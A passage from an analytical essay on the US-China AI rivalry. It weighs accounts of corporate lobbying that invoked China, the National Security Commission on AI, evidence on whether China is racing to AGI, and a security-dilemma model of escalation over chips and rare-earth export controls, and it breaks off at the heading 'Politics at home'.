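The desire for primacy also does not explain US chip policy very well, because it fits both banning sales to China and allowing them. Under President Biden, it meant denying China chips. Under President Trump, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and argued for having Chinese systems run on American chips. The administration has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved like a government in a race.

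### Companies that invoked China

The claim about firms is easier to check because companies do some of their lobbying in public. Yi-Ling Liu's article in Transformer gives the fullest account. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study of technology companies' influence that Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim.

One early case is Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the US Senate in April 2018, after a consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg warned senators that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, Americans would "fall behind Chinese competitors" who worked under different rules. A press photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared answer in case anyone proposed splitting up Facebook, that a break-up would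 strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to get Facebook into the Chinese market. He began citing the Chinese threat publicly when Facebook needed a defence, and the argument did not address the complaint about users' data.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly used China as a fund-raising argument even earlier. According to Liu's account of a report in *The New Yorker*, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman may have believed a rumour, but no public evidence of such a project has emerged, and in 2017 China had trouble competing even in ordinary AI.

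Defence contractors had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. But by Stanford University's count, private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and about $9 billion into Chinese ones. Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. Palantir, a data analysis company whose chief executive, Alex Karp, made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's annual request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which is a lot for the suppliers but was only about 0.2 per cent of its total request for 2024.

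Other companies wanted to avoid regulation. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traced the use of race rhetoric against antitrust measures and data privacy rules, and in favour of state support for large-scale AI. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz financed a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for safety before release. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. He may have had other reasons, but the veto is weak evidence that the China argument worked.

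OpenAI's March 2025 response to the Trump administration's call for advice on AI policy went furthest. Liu counted more than 30 mentions of China, at least one in support of every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and freedom to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI wrote that without access to copyrighted material "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI", as quoted in The Wire China. American courts were then considering whether such training was lawful, and OpenAI faced expensive lawsuits, so it was presenting its own legal risk as a national one.

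The journalist Wright (2025), in *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, tried to test this suspicion. He reasoned that if firms talk about China to get favours, the ones that stress China most should also ask for most. He gave ChatGPT the submissions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and had it rank them on both counts. OpenAI came first on both. It wanted Washington to override state AI rules, shield companies from liability, help finance data centres and promise to buy computing power. As Wright acknowledged, the test is rough. It compares only three companies, relies on one chatbot's judgement, and can't distinguish opportunism from sincere fear, because a company that sincerely feared China would also ask the government for more help.

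Politicians of both parties adopted the firms' language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of the trend, quotes Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both talking about beating China. They were speaking at a May 2025 hearing where Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But the argument did not always win votes. Two months later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI, even though its supporters had invoked the race with China.

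### The National Security Commission on AI

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did more than anyone else to bring the race narrative into government. He was already advising the Pentagon, through its Defense Innovation Board, to use more software and AI when he began talking publicly about the Chinese threat. Lis Siegel, on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, described how Schmidt added China to the case he was already making. Schmidt proposed a national commission on AI and security, and Defence Secretary James Mattis wrote in support of one. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a defence act of August 2018, and Schmidt became its chairman.

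The commission's membership leaves it open to the charge of self-interest. The fifteen commissioners included senior executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were then competing for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The vice-chairman was Robert Work, who as deputy defence secretary had led the Third Offset, the Pentagon's earlier attempt to build its strategy around AI. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. The commission did much of its work in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it. In June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to open its meetings and records to the public.

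In its final report of March 2021, the commission concluded that the United States was unprepared, and that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake it as the leader in AI within a decade. It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. It also said the country should stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. The first three recommendations favoured the four companies whose executives sat on the commission. The controls did not directly benefit these companies, since none of them sold chip-making equipment and all depended on a smooth supply of chips.

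The commission's influence came partly through people who later joined the government. Jason Matheny, a commissioner who had researched existential risk at Oxford and founded the Georgetown research centre CSET, worked on technology in the Biden White House, as did Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who also came from CSET. Liu, citing WIRED, traces key work on the October 2022 chip rules to this group. Matheny and his colleagues were not selling anything to the Pentagon. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that financed CSET, focuses mainly on global catastrophes, although it had also given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic. A commission full of technology executives thus helped to prepare a policy that several technology companies disliked, and the officials who carried it out were more concerned with the dangers of AI than with selling it.

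The first Trump administration had already imposed technology controls on Huawei and SMIC, but the commission probably brought the chip rules forward and made them easier to defend. Siegel calls much of the race narrative "manufactured", but she also says that it would have emerged even without one or two of the people involved. In her account, ideas spread in Washington when people who move between public and private positions take them up, and Schmidt was unusually well placed to do so. Siegel thinks that talk of racing also weakened the campaign for AI ethics, which ended in voluntary commitments.

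### Why the story found an audience

Other lobbyists with money and good contacts have failed to change how Americans see a subject. Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher, attributes this one's success to older American fears of Asia. Her *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) traces two traditions in American writing about the AI race. One is the idea of a "clash of civilizations", in which the West and China differ so deeply that they can hardly cooperate. The other is the "Yellow Peril", the fear that Asian people will overrun or control the West, which makes Chinese people as well as the Chinese state look like a threat.

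Her evidence comes from the language that officials and commentators used. The NSCAI wrote that the AI competition was "also a values competition", and McInerney argued in an earlier essay that such phrases entrench the premise that conflict is inevitable and just. One journalist who worked with the commission attributed China's supposed advantage in AI to Confucius, whose teaching had allegedly made citizens docile about their data. She also compares the alarm about China with the American panic over Japan in the 1980s. The comparison is strong because Japan was a democracy and an ally, so neither communism nor a threat to Taiwan can explain how the United States reacted. President Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on some Japanese electronics in 1987 in a dispute over chips, and the Pentagon began paying for a research consortium to keep American chip makers competitive.

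McInerney does not claim that fear of China is only prejudice, and she condemns the persecution of the Uyghurs. But her method cannot show how much of that fear is prejudice. She collected American press coverage in 2022 and 2023 through keyword alerts and read it closely, without comparing it to coverage of, say, Russian military technology. Americans also feared the Soviet Union, and several Asian governments distrust China too. India banned TikTok in 2020, years before Congress voted to force its sale. McInerney's argument is best read as an account of the audience, since it helps explain why Americans readily believed that China's 2017 plan was a bid for domination and why promoters of that reading needed so little evidence.

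### Gain, belief and cost

People who warned about China often profited from the warning, but they helped start the rivalry only if they changed what the government did. The harsher accounts are true only if they also knew that they were exaggerating. Their profit does not establish either point. The Air Force gained from the missile gap scare, but the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, also greatly overestimated the Soviet force. Belief can also come before the profit, because people who think China is dangerous are more likely to start defence companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a widely read 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Soon afterwards he opened a hedge fund that buys shares in energy, chips and data centres and now manages more than $1.5 billion. He makes money if others act on his warning, but he also staked his career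 on it, which he would have been unlikely to do if he thought it was nonsense.

The chip export rules went through over Nvidia's objections, which is the main problem with the claim that the industry wrote American policy. The race narrative helped companies most when they asked for money or freedom from regulation, but it hurt a company when its sales to China became the issue.

Whether a speaker ever took a position that hurt their own interests is a better guide to sincerity than whether they profited. The table applies this test to the people and companies that appear most often in the opportunistic account.

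| Speaker | Argument about China | What the speaker stood to gain | Position taken at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Rules and break-ups help Chinese firms | Fewer rules for Meta | No clear case |
| Altman, OpenAI | America must win, so the state should help | Public support, looser rules on data | Backed a slowdown in September 2026 |
| Schmidt | China may overtake America | Value of his AI investments, influence | Warned in 2025 against racing to superintelligence |
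| Wang, Scale AI | America must win the "AI war" | Pentagon contracts | Signed the same warning |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Keep advanced chips from China | Weaker Chinese competitors | Gave up Chinese-owned customers, criticised an investor |
| Nvidia | America wins by selling its technology | Chinese sales | No clear case |

Zuckerberg looks opportunistic because his argument changed with his business. In 2018 he warned that American rules would hold Facebook back. By July 2024 Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone in China could download them. Zuckerberg then argued that keeping models closed would not stop China from getting them and would only put American firms at a disadvantage. Either argument might be right, but in both he presented what his company already wanted to do as good for America.

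Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the clearest counterexample. Wright judged his hostility to China more ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's. In 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, which Amodei later said cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. In January 2026, two months after Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Chip controls do benefit Anthropic by holding back Chinese competitors, but a man who only wanted favours would hardly have insulted a company that had just promised to invest billions in his own. This is good evidence that he means what he says, though it doesn't show that he is right.

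Schmidt and Wang are harder to place. In January 2025 Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that America must win the AI war. In March he and Schmidt published a paper with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warning that rival powers racing to superintelligence would be playing "global Russian roulette", as Rendall and colleagues quote it. They proposed that each power threaten to sabotage any rival's dash for superintelligence, to deter it from trying. The two men had probably come to fear such a race more than before, while still wanting the United States to lead in AI for business and war. Those two views are consistent, but readers could not have guessed the first from the advertisement.

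In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). These men ran the companies that had supposedly invented the race. Trump's response that month, as Rendall and colleagues quote it, was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The race narrative had persisted even though some who had promoted it no longer had an interest in it. Sacks called the detailed plan that Amodei published in November "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading firm was seeking rules that would protect it from smaller rivals. Critics can find a profit motive behind racing, slowing down, selling chips and banning them, so profit alone doesn't show which policy is sincere.

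The critics have interests too. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also financed some of the researchers behind the chip rules. Liu discloses this and names the foundation among those who shaped the policy, so her article meets the standard she applies to others.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes beyond who profited and argues that the story itself is false. He calls it a "dangerous fiction" that China is racing the United States to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance, and finds that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A longer passage from him in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) shows that he means the strong versions of the narrative. He accepts that the two countries compete in AI and that the race to AGI is real, but he thinks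 American companies are running that race against one another.

He and the researcher Kristy Loke set out the evidence in The Wire China in September 2025. Most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought that current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. There was no sign of a large state project to build it. The government was focused on getting AI into the economy, so that China could rely less on cheap exports. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025, fits this. It sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent of relevant uses by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Liu that the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years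 from now.

Chinese scientists who do want AGI also disagree about how to reach it. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that making language models larger will work. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, think that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. A government that took their advice would fund robots as well as data centres.

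The evidence from spending and computing power that China is not racing is weaker than it looks. Chinese companies have invested far less than American ones, and the state has not pooled the country's chips to build a single large model. But American controls are one reason that Chinese laboratories have fewer chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with so few advanced chips and so little capital. Such firms would spend less whether or not they wanted to win. The United States has not run a central AGI project either, although in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. If centralised computing is the test, the United States is not racing, and the real contest in both countries is among companies.

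Evidence against the fiction thesis has grown since 2025. Chinese companies are open about their ambitions. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was superintelligence, and he promised to add to an investment plan of 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion). The five-year plan of March 2026 briefly mentions AGI, and specialists at CNAS and ChinaTalk now see AGI as a growing priority for Beijing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites two further signs, a promise of one trillion yuan for the AI industry from the state-owned Bank of China and reports that the authorities had advised leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. The bank's money was for the whole industry, including robotics, over five years. The travel advice shows that officials regarded these people as strategic assets whom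 America might detain or recruit, so the aim was as much to protect them as to race.

The public record therefore supports a narrower claim than either side makes. The Chinese Manhattan Project that Altman claimed existed in 2017 was a fiction, as far as anyone can tell, and American officials who based policy in 2022 and 2023 on a Chinese state dash for AGI had little evidence of one. As of late 2026, several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI and the state is taking more interest, but Rendall and colleagues still found in October that China was not obviously behaving as if it meant to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". A secret programme is possible, but one large enough to matter would need data centres, power lines and many chips that China has trouble getting.

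### Who gains in China

The rivalry has beneficiaries in China too, though American critics of the race narrative say much less about them. Chinese chip makers have gained a great deal from the American threat. Cambricon, which designs AI chips in Beijing, reported revenue in the first half of 2025 more than forty times that of a year earlier, as Chinese buyers lost access to Nvidia's products or lost confidence in them. Washington put Moore Threads, whose founder used to run Nvidia's business in China, on the Entity List in 2023. When the company went public in Shanghai in December 2025, its shares closed the first day at more than five times the offer price. Investors were betting that China would continue to need a substitute for Nvidia.

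Local governments had been just as keen. The chip company HSMC promised Wuhan a factory costing 128 billion yuan, won the support of a district government, and ran out of money in 2020 without producing a commercial chip. That October a spokeswoman for China's planning agency complained of chip companies with no experience, no technology and no talent. HSMC was founded in November 2017, before the ban on ZTE, so the state's existing enthusiasm for self-reliance first attracted such companies. American sanctions then made it easier to ask for money, because a province could present a doubtful factory as a contribution to national survival. In 2022 the authorities began a corruption investigation into Ding Wenwu, who headed the Big Fund, the state's chip investment fund.

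The interests of Chinese firms differ, as those of American firms do. Controls that enlarge the market for Huawei and Cambricon also make work harder for the laboratories that train models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that the restrictions made AI development more expensive and uncertain and complicated the purchase of computing power, though firms found ways to do more with less. Laboratories that present themselves as national champions still prefer foreign chips when they can get them, which is where the question about cost has some relevance in China.

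Few Chinese speakers have faced it in public. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told People's Daily in June 2025 that the United States had exaggerated his company's achievements and that its best single chip was still a generation behind. A chip seller gains little by admitting this, although Ren had a reason to discourage further sanctions. There is little other evidence, because Chinese firms don't publish policy submissions that anyone could search for the word "America", and a Chinese executive who called the American threat overblown would take a greater risk than an American executive who said the same of China.

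Firms' behavior is easier to see when the government chooses for them. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop testing and ordering a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands.

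## The mutual escalation account: how two cautious states can end up racing

By late 2025 both governments were obstructing sales of Nvidia's chips in China, each for its own security. American officials feared what Chinese buyers would do with the chips, and Chinese officials feared what Washington could do to companies that depended on the chips. According to the mutual escalation account, the whole rivalry grew this way, as each side took precautions that the other saw as threats. Two governments that cannot be sure of each other can end up racing like this even without greed or lobbying.

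### Why precautions alarm other states

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950 and traced it to the lack of a higher authority that protects people or states from one another. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted states with householders, who can bar their windows without worrying anyone except burglars. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies, whatever the British intended. A government cannot remove this fear by promising not to attack, because it may change its mind and cannot bind its successors.

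Governments make the problem worse when they assume that others know they mean no harm, because they then take any objection to their arms as a sign of guilt. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson telling a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". American officials who see the chip rules as protection against weapons programmes can easily take Chinese protests the same way.

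Another habit is to leave out the option of restraint. In 1903 a British army memo considered whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and recommended that Britain build. He never mentioned that neither might build. People who compare only an American victory in AI with a Chinese one also leave out restraint by both sides.

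### Attack, defence and AI chips

Jervis argued that the strength of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether anyone can tell the two apart. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) points out that because these conditions vary, the risk of war and the appeal of cooperation vary too, even though the lack of a world government is constant. Combining the two conditions gives four cases.

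| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell attack from defence | Doubly dangerous: cautious states arm and behave like aggressors | Precautions still alarm others, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| Others can tell them apart | Aggression can succeed, but it gives warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis measured the advantage in two ways. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second is whether a state gains by striking first. He thought that most periods of history resembled the top right case. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, largely because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage. Trench warfare proved them wrong, but the belief had already pushed them to move first.

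Nobody yet knows whether AI favours attackers or defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools that find software flaws help both those who fix them and those who exploit them, and it cites one study in which attackers currently have the edge in biological weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defence work. The political scientist James Fearon replies that a state could thwart such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think spies would soon erase any lead. But 1914 suggests that believing that moving first brings an advantage can be dangerous even when the belief is false.

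Attack has had a clear advantage in the contest over supplies. An official can cut off a foreign company's chips or minerals with a notice on a website, while the target may need years and many billions of dollars to replace them. The advantage fades as the target finds substitutes, but it gives both governments a reason to fear depending on the other.

The condition about telling attack from defence fails almost completely for AI chips. Jervis knew that few weapons are purely defensive, but some give clues about their purpose. A fort cannot be moved into a neighbour's territory, and heavy mobile guns are most useful to someone planning to break through a line of forts. No feature of an AI chip gives a similar clue, and the number of chips reveals little either. In January 1939 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, observed that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack,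 and asked what it wanted more arms for. An American official cannot infer hostile intent from the size of a Chinese data centre in the same way, because an ordinary company can find commercial uses for as much computing power as it can afford.

The finished models are only slightly easier to classify. A system that steers drones is clearly military, and a government that repairs flaws in its own software threatens nobody. But general models can do both kinds of work, and a government looking for flaws in its own software usually finds flaws in other people's software too. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

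Many scholars reject the phrase "arms race" for the competition as a whole. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they tend to agree that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, although the competition could include an arms race in its military uses. But competing over a general-purpose technology also widens the rivalry, because the two governments cannot just watch each other's arsenals and leave the rest of the economy alone.

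### A worked example

Suppose a government wants only safety. It values mutual restraint in AI at 4, racing while the other side holds back at 3, both sides racing at 2, and holding back while the other side races at 1. These numbers, which are assumed for illustration, give the same order of preferences as the Stag Hunt, a game Jervis took from Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag, which they all prefer, but each may chase a rabbit for fear that another hunter will.

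Let *q* be the probability that the other side restrains itself. The expected values are:

- Restraint: 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*
- Racing: 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

If a government thinks the other side is at least 50 per cent likely to show restraint, restraint is at least as good a choice as racing. Below that, the government will race even if it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

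The government does not know what kind of rival it faces. Suppose that an expansionist always races, and that a security-seeker restrains itself 80 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent allows for mistakes, domestic pressure and ordinary projects that look like racing from abroad. If *p* is the chance that the rival is an expansionist, then the chance that the rival restrains itself is *q* = 0.8(1 − *p*), which is at least 50 per cent as long as *p* is no more than 37.5 per cent.

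A government that starts with *p* at 20 per cent therefore restrains itself. Then it sees the rival race once. Out of 100 possible rivals, all 20 expansionists would have raced, and so would 16 of the 80 security-seekers. The chance that this rival is an expansionist is now 20 in 36, or about 56 per cent, so the government races too.

Suppose the rival was a security-seeker that had raced by mistake, and it now sees the first government start racing. If it understands that it provoked this, it learns nothing about the other's character, since any government would have responded the same way. But if, like Acheson in 1949, it thinks its own good intentions were obvious, it will make the same calculation and also reach 56 per cent. Both governments are then racing, and each has what it considers evidence against the other. Each gets a payoff of 2 when both could have had 4.

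A government's account of who started the rivalry sets its initial estimate of how likely the other side is to race, and that estimate determines how much evidence the government needs before it begins to race.

| Starting belief that the rival is an expansionist | After seeing it race once | After seeing it race twice | When the government races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 57% | After the second time |
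| 10% | 36% | 74% | After the second time |
| 20% | 56% | 86% | After the first time |
| 40% | 77% | 94% | At once |

An American who has been taught that China set out in 2017 to dominate the world through AI starts near the bottom of the table. One who has been taught that Beijing was responding to the Pentagon and AlphaGo starts higher up. Both can read the same Chinese chip plan, reason correctly from it and recommend opposite policies. The same can happen with two Chinese officials reading a new American export rule, if one has been taught that the United States has tried to hold China down since 1989 and the other that it spent decades helping China grow.

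Past behaviour matters less if the stakes are higher. Suppose the government comes to believe that the winner will dominate the loser for good, so that restraint while the other side races is worth −7 instead of 1. It would then need to be 90 per cent sure that the other side will hold back before doing so itself. In this example even a known security-seeker holds back only 80 per cent of the time, so the government would race even if it were certain that its rival was a security-seeker. The race narrative can therefore cause a race by itself, whatever people believe about who started the rivalry.

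The example is too simple because its expansionists always race, which means a single act of restraint would prove that a rival was harmless. A real expansionist that is behind may decide to wait.

### China's countermeasures

The mutual escalation account predicts that each side's steps will follow the other's. China's mineral restrictions are the best test of this, because its commerce ministry dates its announcements. In May 2023, seven months after the American chip rules, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron. Beijing then turned to minerals whose supply it dominated. China produced about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium, a metal used in radar and power chips, and more than half of its germanium, which is used in optical fibre and night-vision equipment.

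| Chinese measure | Foreign act that came before it | Gap | Was it about chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023: export licences for gallium and germanium | American chip rules of October 2022; Dutch licences for chip-making machines, adopted under American pressure | Nine months; three days | Yes |
| 20 October 2023: licences for some graphite, a battery material | Tighter American chip rules | Three days | Yes |
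| 3 December 2024: ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | New American chip rules and 140 additions to the Entity List | One day | Yes |
| 4 February 2025: licences for tungsten and four other metals | A 10 per cent American tariff | Same day | No |
| 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them | President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs | Two days | No |
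| 9 October 2025: licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods that contain Chinese ones | Extension of the Entity List to companies that listed firms own by half or more | Ten days | Partly |

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and magnets containing some of them go into cars, wind turbines and missiles. The April licences had the greatest effect on ordinary business. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it could not get magnets. Writing in the Cairo Review that month, Paul Triolo counted the stoppages among the costs of American policy and warned that Western countries would have to rebuild whole supply chains. But the measure he had in mind was a response to a tariff, so it is hard to blame it on the chip rules alone.

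The October controls were the most ambitious. According to the Global Rift newsletter's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), they were the first Chinese rare earth controls to cover products made abroad, as Washington's chip controls had long done. The ministry wanted to require licences for foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. It also copied the reasoning behind the American rules, saying it would review case by case any application connected with the most advanced chips or with AI that might have military uses.

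Between April and October the two governments had also shown how easily a truce can lead to a new dispute. On 12 May 2025 they agreed in Geneva to suspend most of their tariffs, and American officials expected China to resume rare earth exports. The next day the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. Beijing protested that this undermined the agreement. It continued to issue rare earth export licences slowly, Trump accused China of violating the deal, and Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Each side thought the other had broken the deal first. They repaired the agreement in London in June, and Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July.

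They pulled back from the October measures as well. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff, then met Xi in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its extension of the Entity List. In November Beijing suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. Global Rift notes that the April 2025 licences stayed in force. The general licensing of gallium and germanium did too.

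The suspensions came up for renewal in November 2026. On the 9th, a day before the first would have lapsed, the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reported that the pause also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, and that the two governments were still negotiating a broader trade deal. On the 24th, eight days after Washington announced further limits on advanced chips, the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral ban to 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). In an escalating spiral, observers would have expected the ministry to let the ban resume.

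Jervis recommended that wary states break a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each can check on the other and neither loses much if the other cheats. The truce, with its short extensions, now works like that. Global Rift instead took the two-month extension as a reminder that China controls the switch.

The timing of the measures is good evidence that Beijing was responding to American policy. But China had prepared for years, so American policy is a weaker explanation of why it wanted chokepoints in the first place. In a speech of April 2020, which a Party journal published that autumn, Xi called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China, so that it could deter or retaliate against anyone who cut off its supplies. A new export control law took effect that December and allowed retaliation in kind. China may also have used rare earths to put pressure on Japan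 in 2010, long before the chip rules. After Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands, traders reported that shipments to Japan had stopped for about two months, though Beijing denied imposing an embargo.

### Jervis's test

Jervis looked for signs of fear in the Cold War, such as suspicion, regret over the hostility and a willingness to pass up needless expansion. Both countries' files on AI are closed, so observers can look for these signs only in public conduct.

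There is strong evidence that each side suspects the other's motives. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier export rules, and in July it let them resume. Many Americans saw this as a concession. At the end of July China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip could be secretly tracked or shut down, which Nvidia denied. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted trackers in exported chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had also said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers would get "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials therefore had some reason to suspect a trap. Americans who distrust China suspect one in its proposals to limit AI.

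The same episode shows how hard it is to design a reassuring measure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that governments will want assurances that a rival's AI work will not upset the balance of power or undermine their nuclear deterrents, and proposes devices in AI chips to help provide those assurances. But the country that buys the chips may see a device made by its rival as their most alarming part.

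Both governments also seem to regret the hostility, or at least the harm it has done them. They suspended their harshest measures in 2025, renewed the truce in 2026 and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety. Frightened governments would do this, but so would calculating ones that had each learned how much the other could hurt them.

The mutual escalation account fits both countries least well on the question of expansion. Beijing does not accept the status quo over Taiwan, and the State Council wanted a leading position in AI before Washington had restricted any AI chips. Washington has sought the largest possible lead in certain technologies. Jervis found that most American civilians who wanted nuclear superiority in the Cold War wanted it for protection. He argued that their motive made little difference, because mutual security became possible only once leaders on both sides gave up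 hope of superiority. If Beijing and Washington each believe that only the leader in AI is safe, they are in what he called a deep security dilemma, and no arrangement can reassure both.

Self-reliance can alarm a rival even when it looks purely defensive, as with China's effort to make its own chips. Jervis observed that a state that could easily bear a breakdown in relations gives others little leverage over its behaviour. Some Americans think that dependence on foreign chips makes Beijing more careful about Taiwan, so they see every Chinese success in replacing those chips as removing a restraint. Chinese planners could see American efforts to mine rare earths outside China the same way.

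On this evidence, the mutual escalation account explains the rivalry's growth better than its beginning. China was already pursuing self-reliance, and Americans were already alarmed by China's AI plans, before the chip rules. From 2022 the exchanges became faster, more specific and easier to trace, and at several points each government was clearly reacting to what the other had just done. Even then, half the foreign acts in the table of countermeasures had little or nothing to do with AI.

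### If only one side is racing

One objection is that a spiral needs two participants, while Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence.

Triolo replies in The Cairo Review that the story of a race is becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the phrase in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a false rumour that it is about to fail and all withdraw their money. On Merton's definition, the belief has to be false at the start. Triolo's argument therefore requires that China was not racing to AGI when Americans first said it was, and the record up to 2022 supports this.

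In this account, American officials come to believe that whichever country first builds AGI will gain a decisive and lasting advantage, and they restrict China's chips to prevent it from winning. Chinese officials infer from the restrictions and the reason for them that Washington expects AGI soon and would use it against China, so they give AGI a higher priority and hurry to build their own chips. Americans then cite this response as proof that they were right, and all of this can happen without anyone lying. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge part of this danger, writing that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

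Triolo thought the worst moment would come when one government believed the other was about to succeed. If Beijing concluded that American companies were close to AGI and were using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not have considered it. Each government might also pick one or two companies and give them all the computing power they needed, which would make those companies targets.

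The evidence that the prophecy has already come true is mixed. According to Triolo, even Eric Schmidt now more or less admits that the export controls sped up China's progress in AI. American restrictions did push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, but building a stronger chip industry doesn't mean China is racing to AGI. Chinese leaders and companies have shown more interest in AGI since 2023, and that could also be a response to ChatGPT, which would have impressed them even without American restrictions. The public evidence so far is consistent with the prophecy, but proving it would require Chinese documents in which officials cite American talk of a race as their reason for pursuing AGI.

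The objection therefore holds for superintelligence, at least up to 2022, but not for the rivalry as a whole, because both countries have been actively competing over chips and minerals since at least 2023.

### Politics at home

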